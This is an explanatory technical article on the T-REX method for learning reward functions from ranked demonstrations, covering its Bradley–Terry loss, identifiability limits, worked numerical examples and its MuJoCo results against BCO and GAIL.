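# Trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation (T-REX) and its Atari and MuJoCo results

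## What is reward learning from ranked demonstrations, and what was it meant to fix?

Reward learning from ranked demonstrations trains a computer program to do a task using recordings of earlier attempts, ordered from worst to best. A neural network first learns from the ordering to estimate how good each moment of the task is. The program then practises until it reaches moments that the network rates highly. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to video games and simulated robots under the name Trajectory-ranked Reward EXtrapolation, or T-REX. They wanted to remove a limit on programs that learn by example, which seldom do much better than whoever gave the examples.

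### States, rewards and policies

The Atari game Breakout is a simple example for introducing the vocabulary. A player moves a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks, scoring points for each brick destroyed. According to the Farama Foundation's *Breakout* documentation, the player has five lives and four actions: do nothing, serve the ball, move right, and move left.

A state is the situation at one moment. For Atari games, Brown and colleagues used the last four screen images together, and a single still image would not show which way the ball is travelling. A policy is a rule that chooses an action in each state. The reward is the number attached to each moment, here the points for a brick, and the return is the sum of the rewards over a whole game. A recording of one game, state after state, is a trajectory. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy by trial and error to raise its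 expected return,

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t)\right],$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $r(s_t)$ is the reward in the state at time $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for a little less.

Reinforcement learning needs a reward. Breakout has a score that can serve as one, but most jobs that people might want a robot to do have no score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of scrambling an egg. An engineer could write a simple formula over the robot's sensor readings, but the robot might maximise it without producing anything the engineer would call scrambled eggs.

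### Why imitation inherits the demonstrator's faults

Imitation learning replaces the missing reward with demonstrations, which are trajectories of someone else doing the task. The simplest version, behavioural cloning, trains a program to predict which action the demonstrator took on a given screen. It needs a lot of data because small errors carry the program into states the demonstrator never visited, where its predictions get worse. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead looks for a reward function under which the demonstrator's behaviour would be optimal, then runs reinforcement learning on that function.

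Suppose the demonstrator is a novice who breaks a dozen bricks and loses all five balls. Cloning copies the misses along with the hits. The novice was presumably trying to break bricks, and IRL could infer that goal. But IRL usually looks for a reward that makes the demonstrated play near-optimal, and such a reward must make losing the balls near-optimal too.

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, proved a sharp version of this. They described a policy by its occupancy measure $\rho_\pi(s,a)$, the discounted frequency with which the policy visits state $s$ and takes action $a$ there. They then showed that a standard form of IRL (maximum causal entropy IRL), with no restriction on the reward function, followed by reinforcement learning, yields a policy whose occupancy measure equals the demonstrator's exactly. Expected return is just a weighted sum,

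$$J(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a),$$

so two policies with the same occupancy measure earn the same return under every reward function, including the true one. In this idealised case the novice's pupil scores what the novice scored.

This limit has exceptions. Tucker, Gleave and Russell (2018), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games*, pointed out that Bayesian and maximum entropy IRL already allow for an imperfect demonstrator. Both assume that the demonstrator picks an action with probability proportional to $\exp Q^*(s,a)$, where $Q^*$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ and playing perfectly from then on. Good actions are likely under this model, but bad ones are still possible, so a policy that optimises the recovered reward can avoid the demonstrator's slips and beat the demonstrations. Ho and Ermon's policy reproduces the slips as well because it keeps a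 bonus for randomness. Brown and colleagues granted that maximum entropy methods tolerate "limited and occasional suboptimality". Habitual mistakes are still a problem, because under this model a novice who keeps the paddle on the left in every game appears to value the left side of the screen.

Another, older problem with IRL is that many rewards, not all of them trivial, fit the same demonstrations. If every state has a reward of zero, for example, every policy has a return of zero, so any set of demonstrations is optimal, whether it comes from a novice or a champion. Later methods narrow this ambiguity only under certain conditions. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), adversarial IRL, a widely used modern family of methods, recovers the reward up to an added constant when, among other things, the true reward depends only on the state and the environment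 is deterministic.

### The T-REX proposal

Brown and colleagues looked for a reward function that "explains" the ranking of the demonstrations, whereas standard IRL, in their words, seeks one that "justifies" the demonstrations themselves. T-REX starts from a set of demonstrations ordered from worst to best, all of which may be poor. It trains a neural network $\hat r_\theta(s)$ to assign rewards to states so that better demonstrations get higher totals, using a loss based on predicting which demonstration in each pair ranks higher. It then discards the demonstrations and trains a policy by reinforcement learning on the learned reward. If the network has learned what separates a 30-point game of Breakout from a 5-point game, it may also rate a 200-point game above both, even though its training data included no such game. T-REX depends on this step, which Brown and colleagues called extrapolation.

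A ranking disposes of the all-zero reward at once. If demonstration $\tau_2$ is strictly better than $\tau_1$, the learned reward must satisfy

$$\sum_{s\in\tau_1}\hat r_\theta(s)<\sum_{s\in\tau_2}\hat r_\theta(s),$$

and $0<0$ is false. The same argument removes any constant reward, provided the two trajectories are equally long. (If the better game is also the longer one, a constant positive reward passes the test.)

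The 2019 paper supported extrapolation with experiments but offered no theory of when it should work. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019), written by three of the same four authors, supplied some a few months later. It considers rewards that are a weighted sum of state features, $w^{T}\phi(s)$. Each comparison between two trajectories then cuts the space of possible weights with a plane and rules out one side. The paper proves that $\log_2\!\big(1/(1-x/100)\big)$ random cuts are enough to remove $x$ per cent of the ambiguity, so seven would remove 99 per cent. Cuts from a real ranking are not random, and many are redundant. Twelve ranked demonstrations give 66 pairs, but the eleven comparisons between neighbours imply all the others. The formula is therefore more reliable for showing that comparisons reduce ambiguity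 than for estimating by how much.

They also gave a condition that guarantees beating the average demonstration:

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\mathcal D)>\epsilon_\Phi+\frac{2\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty}{1-\gamma}.$$

The left side is the gap between the best possible return and the demonstrations' average return. On the right side, $\epsilon_\Phi$ measures how far the trained policy's behaviour is from optimal behaviour, and $\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty$ is the largest error of the learned reward in any single state. Worse demonstrations widen the gap, which makes the condition easier to meet. The condition is still strict, because with $\gamma=0.99$ it multiplies the largest error by 200. A neural network that takes screen images as input is unlikely to be guaranteed to meet it, so the case for T-REX has to rest on tests.

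### The test tasks: Atari and MuJoCo

Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on two families of tasks that reinforcement learning researchers already shared. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), by Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, had introduced one of them, a software interface to hundreds of Atari 2600 games. The interface became more important in AI research over the next few years, and *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) lists DQN among the resulting successes, as the first program to reach human-level control in a large fraction of the games. The T-REX tests used eight games: Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Hero, Pong, Q\*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders.

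MuJoCo, short for Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact, is a physics engine. In the tasks built on it, a policy controls a simulated body. HalfCheetah is a two-dimensional runner with two legs. According to Gym's *Half Cheetah* documentation, the policy receives 17 numbers describing the runner and sets the torque on six joints. Hopper has one leg and Ant has four. The aim in all three is to move forward as fast as possible without falling.

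Atari games and MuJoCo tasks pose quite different problems for reward learning. Tucker and colleagues counted 28,224 input numbers for an Atari state after the usual image downscaling, against 376 for the humanoid, one of the larger MuJoCo bodies. Atari rewards also change abruptly, since a shot that misses its target by one pixel scores nothing, whereas forward speed in MuJoCo varies smoothly.

Atari and MuJoCo tasks both have a true reward that experimenters can hide from the learner and consult afterwards. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues gave this as a reason for choosing Atari in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), since it permits an objective score and lets a computer stand in for human judges. This makes for clean experiments, although these tasks don't need a learned reward because the true one is already available.

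### PPO, BCO and GAIL

Three existing algorithms appear throughout the T-REX experiments. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is the reinforcement learning algorithm. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed it to alternate between collecting experience with the current policy and making several passes of small improvements on that experience. The improvements maximise

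$$\hat{\mathbb E}_t\left[\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\right],$$

where $\hat A_t$ estimates how much better an action turned out than the policy's average in that state, and $\rho_t$ is the new policy's probability of the action divided by the old policy's. The clipping removes any gain from pushing that ratio further than $\epsilon$ from 1 in the profitable direction, which discourages the policy from lurching on thin evidence. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured 0.82 with $\epsilon=0.2$ and −0.39 without clipping.

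Brown and colleagues trained a policy with PPO on the true reward and used copies saved partway through training to produce the poor demonstrations. They later ran PPO again, from scratch, on the learned reward to get the final policy.

The T-REX paper compared its method with Behavioral Cloning from Observation (BCO) and Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning (GAIL). *Behavioral Cloning from Observation* (Torabi, Warnell and Stone, 2018) addressed demonstrations that don't record the actions, such as online tutorial videos. A BCO agent first acts at random to learn an inverse dynamics model, which estimates an action from the states before and after it. It then uses this model to infer the demonstrator's missing actions and trains a policy to copy them.

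GAIL trains two networks, a discriminator and a policy. The discriminator learns to tell the demonstrator's state-action pairs from the policy's, and the policy learns to produce pairs that the discriminator cannot tell from the demonstrator's. Brown and colleagues called GAIL a state-of-the-art IRL algorithm, but Fu, Luo and Levine had written in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) that GAIL "does not recover reward functions at all".

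BCO and GAIL both try to match the demonstrator's behaviour, so poor demonstrations put them at a disadvantage. Brown and colleagues offset this slightly by giving BCO only the best demonstration on MuJoCo and training GAIL on ten demonstrations from the best saved policy on Atari. They also gave GAIL the demonstrator's actions, which T-REX never received. But neither BCO nor GAIL received the ranking, so a win for T-REX reflects this extra information as well as the method.

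### What came before, and what was new

Before 2019, researchers had already trained policies from people's rankings of trajectories, but with rewards that were linear in hand-chosen features, such as distances or speeds. This can work for a small control problem but is impractical for raw screen images. Syed and Schapire proved in 2008 that a learner can outperform its demonstrator if it knows in advance which features are good and which are bad, but supplying that information is most of the work of writing a reward function.

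Christiano and colleagues removed the hand-made features. Their system showed people pairs of clips one or two seconds long, asked which was better, and fitted a neural network to the answers while the policy was still training. It worked on both Atari and MuJoCo tasks, and the experiments with real human feedback took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time per task. People had to remain available during training, which Christiano and colleagues thought mattered because new comparisons stopped the policy from exploiting mistakes in the learned reward. T-REX uses the same loss function but learns the reward before the policy starts training and doesn't update it afterwards, so it lacks this protection.

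Ibarz and colleagues' method, the most similar to T-REX, combined demonstrations with comparisons on Atari. It needed the demonstrator's actions and, by Brown and colleagues' count, 3,400 preference labels during training. It exceeded the best demonstration in three of nine games, but its demonstrations were hard to beat because they scored on average 38 times better than those given to T-REX.

Pure IRL had done badly on Atari. Tucker and colleagues adapted adversarial IRL, then a leading method on simulated robots, to take screen images, and found that it never beat random play on Atari games. With a larger pool of training examples and other fixes, it scored some points in the racing game Enduro, where the expert scored over 400. The demonstrations came from a policy trained on the true reward, so their quality cannot explain the poor results. They blamed the instability of adversarial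 training and thought better stabilisation might fix it. T-REX avoids this problem because fitting a reward to ranked demonstrations is an ordinary classification task, which requires no adversary and no game play.

T-REX was new in its combination of method and test. It learned a deep reward function from a small set of demonstrations ranked in advance, without using the demonstrator's actions or asking anyone questions during training. The researchers then tested whether that reward held up on behaviour better than any in the demonstrations. They reported policies that beat the best demonstration in seven of eight Atari games and in most of the MuJoCo tests. They believed they were the first to do this on tasks as complex as Atari without active human supervision or access to the true reward.

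In the main experiments, Brown and colleagues used the true reward to rank the demonstrations, sorting them by game score or simulator return. The network received only the resulting order, which contains much less information than the scores but had no mistakes in it.

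## How does a ranking become a reward function?

T-REX turns a ranking into a reward function by training a classifier to predict which of two stretches of play came from the higher-ranked demonstration. The classifier can do this only by assigning a number to every frame, adding up the numbers in each stretch, and comparing the totals. After training, the numbers for individual frames are the learned reward.

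### The algorithm from start to finish

The input is a list of demonstrations $\tau_1,\dots,\tau_m$, ordered from worst to best. Each demonstration is a sequence of frames, and each frame is a single state. Brown and colleagues did not specify a ranking method. A person could compare demonstrations two at a time or rate each on a scale, because training uses only the order.

```
input: demonstrations τ_1 ... τ_m, ordered worst to best
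       reward network r_θ with random weights θ

repeat many times:
    draw two demonstrations τ_i and τ_j with i < j
    cut a snippet a from τ_i and an equally long snippet b from τ_j
    A ← sum of r_θ(s) over the frames s in a
    B ← sum of r_θ(s) over the frames s in b
    loss ← log(1 + exp(A − B))
    change θ slightly to lower the loss

freeze θ
train a new policy by reinforcement learning, with r_θ(s) as the reward
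```

The last line needs no special algorithm. Reinforcement learning uses records of a state, an action, the reward that followed and the next state. T-REX replaces the reward in each record with $\hat r_\theta(s)$. Brown and colleagues used PPO, but any reinforcement learning algorithm will work, according to DI-engine's *TREX* documentation, which accompanies an open-source version of the method.

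### The Bradley–Terry loss

The predicted return of a trajectory or snippet is $\hat J_\theta(\tau)=\sum_{s\in\tau}\hat r_\theta(s)$. Training aims for $\hat J_\theta(\tau_i)<\hat J_\theta(\tau_j)$ whenever $\tau_j$ ranks higher. The number of pairs that violate this inequality measures success but is useless for training, because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves the count unchanged and so gives no direction for improvement.

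T-REX therefore turns the two returns into a probability, using a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. Each item in their model has a positive strength, and its chance of winning a comparison is its share of the two strengths. T-REX takes $\exp\hat J_\theta(\tau)$ as the strength, which is positive whatever the return:

$$P(\tau_i\prec\tau_j)=\frac{e^{\hat J_\theta(\tau_j)}}{e^{\hat J_\theta(\tau_i)}+e^{\hat J_\theta(\tau_j)}}.$$

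Dividing top and bottom by $e^{\hat J_\theta(\tau_j)}$ leaves a function of the difference alone,

$$P(\tau_i\prec\tau_j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat J_\theta(\tau_j)-\hat J_\theta(\tau_i))}}=\sigma\big(\hat J_\theta(\tau_j)-\hat J_\theta(\tau_i)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Solving for the difference gives $\log\frac{P}{1-P}=\hat J_\theta(\tau_j)-\hat J_\theta(\tau_i)$, so the gap between two returns is the log-odds that the second trajectory is the better one.

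The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, summed over the training pairs:

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=-\sum_{\tau_i\prec\tau_j}\log P(\tau_i\prec\tau_j)=\sum_{\tau_i\prec\tau_j}\log\!\big(1+e^{\hat J_\theta(\tau_i)-\hat J_\theta(\tau_j)}\big).$$

This is the ordinary cross-entropy loss for a two-class classifier. As the blogger danieltakeshi explains in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Preferences*, the target assigns probability 1 to "$\tau_j$ is better" and 0 to the alternative. For a tie, the target can assign 0.5 to each, and the loss is then lowest when the two returns are equal.

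### A worked example

Suppose the network gives a snippet from the worse demonstration a return of 0.6 and a snippet from the better one a return of 1.1. The strengths are $e^{0.6}=1.82$ and $e^{1.1}=3.00$, so

$$P=\frac{3.00}{1.82+3.00}\approx 0.62,\qquad -\log 0.62\approx 0.47.$$

The network ranks the two trajectories correctly but without much confidence. A predicted probability of 50 per cent would give a loss of 0.69, and swapping the two predicted returns would give 0.97.

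The next training step depends on the derivative of the loss with respect to each frame's reward. This derivative is $-(1-P)$ for every frame in the better snippet and $+(1-P)$ for every frame in the worse one. In the example, $1-P$ is 0.38. If each frame's reward were a separate adjustable number, each snippet had 50 frames, and the step size were 0.01, one step of gradient descent would add about 0.0038 to the reward of each frame in the better snippet and subtract the same amount from each frame in the worse one. The better snippet's return would rise from 1.1 to 1.29 and the worse one's would fall from 0.6 to 0.41, raising the probability to 0.71 and cutting the loss to 0.35.

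The size of the push depends on how wrong the prediction is:

| Better return minus worse return | Probability of the correct order | Loss | Push on each frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

Each comparison pushes the predicted reward of every frame in a snippet by the same amount, including frames in which nothing happened. Differences between frames emerge over many comparisons. The opening screen of Breakout appears in good and bad games alike, so the pushes on its reward roughly cancel, while the reward for a screen that occurs mainly in good games goes up more often than down.

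In the real method the frames share one set of weights, and the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal L=-(1-P)\Big[\sum_{s\in b}\nabla_\theta\hat r_\theta(s)-\sum_{s\in a}\nabla_\theta\hat r_\theta(s)\Big],$$

with $b$ the better snippet and $a$ the worse. A change to the weights also alters the reward of frames outside both snippets. If the network comes to give higher rewards to walls with more bricks missing, an emptier wall than any in the demonstrations may get a higher reward still. Extrapolation depends on this side effect, and the loss contains no term that checks it.

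### Thousands of examples from twelve demonstrations

Twelve demonstrations give only $12\times 11/2=66$ pairs, far too few to train a network that takes screen images as input. Comparing short snippets of the trajectories provides many more examples. A trajectory of 1,000 frames contains 951 different 50-frame snippets, so two such trajectories give $951^2$, or about 900,000, snippet pairs, and 66 pairs of trajectories give about 60 million. Brown and colleagues sampled 5,000 snippet pairs for each MuJoCo reward network and 6,000 for most Atari games.

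These examples are much less varied than one would expect from their number. Many overlap, and all their labels follow from one ordering of twelve items. There are about 479 million such orderings, so the labels together contain at most 29 bits of information. The snippets do add variety in the images, which makes it harder for the network to fit the ranking by memorising a few frames.

### Why the labels are noisy

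A snippet inherits its label from the full demonstration, without any check that the snippet itself shows better play. A 30-point game of Breakout has stretches in which the ball just drifts, and a 5-point game has five moments when a brick breaks, so some snippet pairs carry the wrong label even when the ranking is perfect.

A simple model gives a rough estimate of how many labels are wrong. Assume that two games each last 1,000 frames and that bricks break at random moments. A 50-frame snippet then contains an average of 1.5 broken bricks in the 30-point game and 0.25 in the 5-point game. If the counts follow Poisson distributions, the snippet from the better game has more broken bricks 69 per cent of the time, the two tie 25 per cent of the time, and the label is wrong in the remaining 6 per cent. Most of the noise comes from demonstrations of similar quality, such as games of 30 and 25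 points, for which the label is right only 43 per cent of the time and wrong 32 per cent.

Training can still work despite the wrong labels because correct ones outnumber them. The Bradley–Terry loss also allows for conflicting labels. If one kind of snippet beats another in three of every four comparisons, the loss is lowest when its predicted return is higher by $\log 3\approx 1.1$, which gives it a 75 per cent probability of being preferred.

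Christiano and colleagues used the formula to model a person's choice between two clips after watching both, whereas T-REX uses it to model which clip came from the higher-ranked demonstration. A frame can therefore earn a high reward because it is typical of good games, whether or not the player scores at that moment.

### The start-time rule for Atari

For most Atari games, Brown and colleagues first cut a snippet from the worse trajectory, starting at time $t_i$, and then cut an equally long one from the better trajectory, starting at some $t_j\ge t_i$. They found that this worked better than choosing both snippets at random and suggested two likely reasons.

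The rule is there for two reasons. First, it removes comparisons between a late part of a worse trajectory and an early part of a better one. In Breakout, the end of a 5-point game shows a wall with five bricks missing, and the start of a 30-point game shows a full wall. Without the rule, a random draw could pair them and label the full wall as better. Second, the rule encourages rewards that keep rising as the player makes progress. A similar justification in DI-engine is that later states in a trajectory are usually better than earlier ones.

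The source file *ding.reward_model.trex_reward_model*, from the same open-source library, shows how strong the preference for late frames is. The code picks the worse snippet's start at random from the positions available in the shorter demonstration, then picks the better snippet's start at random between that point and the last possible one. If the demonstrations are equally long, the worse snippet starts on average halfway through the available range, and the better one starts three quarters of the way through.

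The start-time rule makes elapsed time a shortcut. A reward equal to the number of frames since the game began would order every snippet pair correctly, except for ties when both start together, even though it contains no information about playing well. The network doesn't receive the elapsed time directly, but some screens reveal it. High accuracy on these training pairs is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned what earns points. Brown and colleagues described the rule only for Atari, and they sampled MuJoCo snippets at random.

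### The free constant and the free scale

Many reward functions have exactly the same loss. Add a constant $c$ to the reward of every frame. Two snippets of length $L$ both gain $cL$, and

$$(\hat J_\theta(b)+cL)-(\hat J_\theta(a)+cL)=\hat J_\theta(b)-\hat J_\theta(a),$$

so no probability changes. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, point out that more data cannot help, and that the constant can change which policy is optimal when episodes vary in length. The previous argument against constant rewards still holds: a reward that is the same everywhere cannot explain a strict ranking. But once a reward does explain it, the loss is indifferent to its overall level. (Enduro is an exception, because its training pairs could differ in length.)

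The network's last layer adds a trainable bias to every frame's reward. Both snippets have $L$ frames, so the bias adds the same amount to each snippet's total and cancels when the two are compared. Its gradient is therefore zero, and the level of the learned reward depends on the random starting weights and on side effects of training the other parameters.

The scale of the reward is undetermined in a different way. Suppose the reward already orders every training pair correctly, so that each gap $\Delta$ is positive. Multiplying all rewards by $k>1$ then reduces each term of the loss from $\log(1+e^{-\Delta})$ to $\log(1+e^{-k\Delta})$. In the worked example, doubling the rewards cuts the loss from 0.47 to 0.31, and multiplying them by ten cuts it to 0.007. The loss approaches zero as $k$ grows but never reaches it, so no finite reward function minimises it. Wrongly ordered pairs limit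 the scale, because scaling up increases their loss. Noisy snippets usually leave some pairs wrongly ordered, unless the network memorises the snippets.

Multiplying a reward by a positive number does not change which policy is optimal, but it can disrupt training, so Brown and colleagues rescaled the rewards before passing them to PPO. In MuJoCo they divided each network's output by its standard deviation, and in Atari they passed it through a logistic function, which maps every reward to between 0 and 1. The logistic function makes the free additive constant matter. Rewards of −2 and 2 become 0.12 and 0.88, but if both are raised by 10 they become 0.9997 and 0.999994, which are almost indistinguishable. The DI-engine source file also includes a penalty on the absolute size of rewards, which would limit both their level and their scale, but the file multiplies it by zero.

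Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much comparisons can reveal with unlimited data. Error-free comparisons of every possible stretch of behaviour show only which is better, not by how much, and always leave the reward's scale undetermined. Comparisons with errors can be more informative. If a judge errs at exactly the rate that the Bradley–Terry formula predicts, errors are more common when two stretches are close in reward, so the size of each gap can be inferred from the error rates. T-REX's snippet labels contain errors, but these come from cutting up trajectories and need not follow the formula.

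A ranking may not contain enough information to identify the best policy when outcomes depend on chance. Knox and colleagues give the example of a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of winning and losing, where losing is worth −10. If winning is worth 11, the gamble is worth 0.5 on average and is the right choice. If winning is worth 9, the gamble is worth −0.5 on average and is the wrong choice. Both cases rank winning above safety and safety above losing, so a reward function can reproduce the ranking perfectly and still lead to the wrong policy.

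### Why the middle return settles halfway

The loss itself also affects the spacing between predicted returns. In *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020) proved that with three ranked trajectories, the middle return ends up exactly halfway between the other two. They stated the result for D-REX, a successor to T-REX that uses the same loss but generates its own ranking by adding noise to a cloned policy.

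Call the returns $J_1$, $J_2$ and $J_3$, from worst to best, and treat them as numbers that training can set freely. Hold $J_1$ and $J_3$ fixed, since otherwise they would drift apart forever for the reason just given. Two of the three comparisons involve $J_2$:

$$\ell(J_2)=\log(1+e^{J_1-J_2})+\log(1+e^{J_2-J_3}).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$-\sigma(J_1-J_2)+\sigma(J_2-J_3)=0.$$

The logistic function never takes the same value twice, so $J_1-J_2=J_2-J_3$, and

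$$J_2=\frac{J_1+J_3}{2}.$$

Both terms of $\ell$ are convex, which makes this the only minimum. The true returns appear nowhere in the proof.

If three Breakout games score 5, 6 and 30 points, and the predicted returns of the worst and best are fixed at 0 and 4, spacing the returns in proportion to the points would put the middle game at 0.16. The two loss terms that compare it with the other games would then add up to 0.64. Their sum is lowest at the halfway point, 2, where it is 0.25. The middle return would also be 2 if the games scored 5, 29 and 30 points. With four trajectories and the same outer returns, the middle two settle at about 1.21 and 2.79, so the spacing is no longer even, but it still depends only on position in the ranking.

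A neural network must give identical frames identical rewards wherever they occur, which limits how freely it can set each return. Suppose it could only give a fixed reward $w$ for each broken brick. The three returns would be $5w$, $6w$ and $30w$, which are in the correct proportions for every positive $w$, so the loss could affect only the scale. At the other extreme, a network flexible enough to distinguish each demonstration could set the three returns independently, and the loss would push the middle one towards the midpoint of the other two. Real networks lie somewhere between these extremes. Training on snippets also works against the midpoint, because snippets from a 5-point and a 6-point game look much alike, and a network that cannot distinguish them cannot give them very different returns.

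Chen and colleagues tested the spacing built into D-REX by adding noise to trained policies in five Atari games and five MuJoCo tasks. D-REX's assumption about how performance falls with noise fitted the results with an average $R^2$ of 0.81, where 1 is a perfect fit. An S-shaped curve reached 0.996, partly because it had four adjustable parameters. The built-in spacing was therefore a fair approximation on average, though the fit varied considerably between tasks.

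### A ranking that leads to the wrong action

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) gives a case in which the T-REX loss leads to the wrong behaviour even though every comparison is correct and one demonstrator is perfect. The task has a single step and three actions. The first action has a true reward of 1, and the other two have a true reward of 0. The best demonstrator always takes the first action and the worst always takes the third. Two identical middling demonstrators nearly always take the second, but take the first with a small probability $\rho$.

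The training set compares the best demonstrator with the worst, and each middling demonstrator with the worst. Kim and colleagues also require the three learned rewards to be non-negative and to sum to one. Any reward spent on the third action only hurts, so the solution has the form $(t,\,1-t,\,0)$, with loss

$$-2\log\sigma\big(\rho t+(1-\rho)(1-t)\big)-\log\sigma(t).$$

With $\rho=0.01$, the correct reward ($t=1$) has a loss of 1.69. The loss is lowest, at 1.32, when $t=0$ and the second action gets the entire reward. A policy trained on this reward would always take the second action, which is worthless.

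The result relies on each of its assumptions. Because the rewards must sum to one, giving more to either of the first two actions leaves less for the other, and the duplicated demonstrator means that two comparisons favour the second action while one favours the first. With only one middling demonstrator, the optimum gives the first action slightly more reward than the second. The training set also omits the full ranking's comparisons between the best demonstrator and the two middling ones. Adding both comparisons makes the loss 2.32 for the correct reward and 3.94 for the wrong one, and the correct reward becomes the optimum. The example does not describe the T-REX experiments, in which Brown and colleagues drew pairs from the whole ranking and did not fix the sum of the rewards. It still proves that correct comparisons alone do not guarantee the correct reward, and that the choice of pairs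 can determine which reward minimises the loss.

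## Did the learned policies beat the best demonstration in MuJoCo?

In seven of the eight MuJoCo tests that Brown and colleagues ran in 2019, the policy trained on the learned reward travelled farther than the best demonstration. The gains ranged from 37 per cent farther to four times as far. In the eighth test, which used Ant, the policy covered less than a seventh of the best demonstration's distance.

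### Making poor demonstrations on purpose

To get demonstrations of varied quality, Brown and colleagues trained a PPO policy on each of three tasks (HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant) for 500 training steps and saved a checkpoint every five steps, about 100 per task. They generated one trajectory of 1,000 time steps from each checkpoint and sorted the trajectories by true return.

It isn't clear how much training the policy had. Brown and colleagues equated the 500 training steps with 64,000 simulation steps, or 128 per training step. In their later D-REX experiments, which used the same PPO software, they counted 10,240 simulation steps for every five training steps, or 2,048 per training step. At that rate, 500 training steps would be about a million simulation steps.

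They then formed overlapping stages from the bottom of each sorted list. HalfCheetah's three stages contained the worst 9, 12 and 24 trajectories, and Hopper's contained the worst 9, 12 and 18. Ant had two stages, with the worst 12 and the worst 40. Each later stage therefore adds better demonstrations and gives more pairs to compare, since nine trajectories give 36 pairs and forty give 780. A few extra trajectories could make the best demonstration much harder to beat. In HalfCheetah, the three added in stage 2 raised the best distance from 12.52 to 44.98.

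The reward function was an ensemble of five small neural networks. Each network trained on its own 5,000 random pairs of 50-step snippets, a precaution against overfitting. The final policy then trained with PPO on

$$r(s,a)=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}\frac{\hat r_k(s)}{\sigma_k}-c\,\lVert a\rVert^{2},$$

where $\hat r_k$ is the output of network $k$ and $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of that output. The last term is the control penalty from Gym, the software library that supplied the tasks. It charges the policy for large joint torques $a$, with a weight $c$.

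Brown and colleagues scored the final policies by distance travelled, measured from the body's last position. They ranked the demonstrations by Gym's true reward, which also includes the control penalty and, for Hopper and Ant, a bonus for staying upright. A policy that balanced on the spot could therefore get a respectable return but would score almost nothing on distance.

### The distances

The appendix to the T-REX paper gives the distances below, with standard deviations in brackets. For the learned policies, Brown and colleagues ran PPO five times and recorded five rollouts from each run. The last two columns show the ratio of T-REX's distance to that of the best demonstration and to that of PPO trained on the true reward.

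| Task and stage | Best demonstration | T-REX | BCO | GAIL | PPO on true reward | T-REX ÷ best demonstration | T-REX ÷ PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah 1 | 12.52 (1.04) | 46.90 (1.89) | 7.71 (8.35) | 7.39 (4.12) | 199.11 (9.08) | 3.75 | 0.24 |
| HalfCheetah 2 | 44.98 (0.60) | 61.56 (10.96) | 23.59 (8.33) | 8.42 (3.43) | 199.11 (9.08) | 1.37 | 0.31 |
| HalfCheetah 3 | 89.87 (8.15) | 143.40 (3.84) | 57.13 (19.14) | 26.28 (12.73) | 199.11 (9.08) | 1.60 | 0.72 |
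| Hopper 1 | 3.70 (0.01) | 15.13 (3.21) | 3.52 (0.14) | 8.09 (3.25) | 15.94 (1.47) | 4.09 | 0.95 |
| Hopper 2 | 5.40 (0.12) | 10.10 (1.68) | 4.41 (1.45) | 10.99 (2.35) | 15.94 (1.47) | 1.87 | 0.63 |
| Hopper 3 | 7.95 (1.64) | 15.80 (0.37) | 4.58 (1.07) | 12.63 (3.66) | 15.94 (1.47) | 1.99 | 0.99 |
| Ant 1 | 1.56 (1.28) | 4.93 (2.86) | 1.06 (1.79) | 0.95 (2.06) | 182.23 (8.98) | 3.16 | 0.03 |
| Ant 2 | 54.64 (22.09) | 7.34 (2.50) | 26.56 (12.96) | 5.84 (4.08) | 182.23 (8.98) | 0.13 | 0.04 |

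The paper also reports a standard deviation for the best demonstration, so the distance given for it is presumably an average over repeated runs of the saved policy rather than the result of the one recorded trajectory.

Most of T-REX's wins are large compared with the spread of its distances. The narrowest is on HalfCheetah's stage 2, where the lead of 16.58 is about 1.5 times T-REX's standard deviation. If the 25 distances followed a bell curve, one or two would have fallen short of the best demonstration. On Ant's stage 1, the distances are so small and scattered that the ratio of 3.16 means little.

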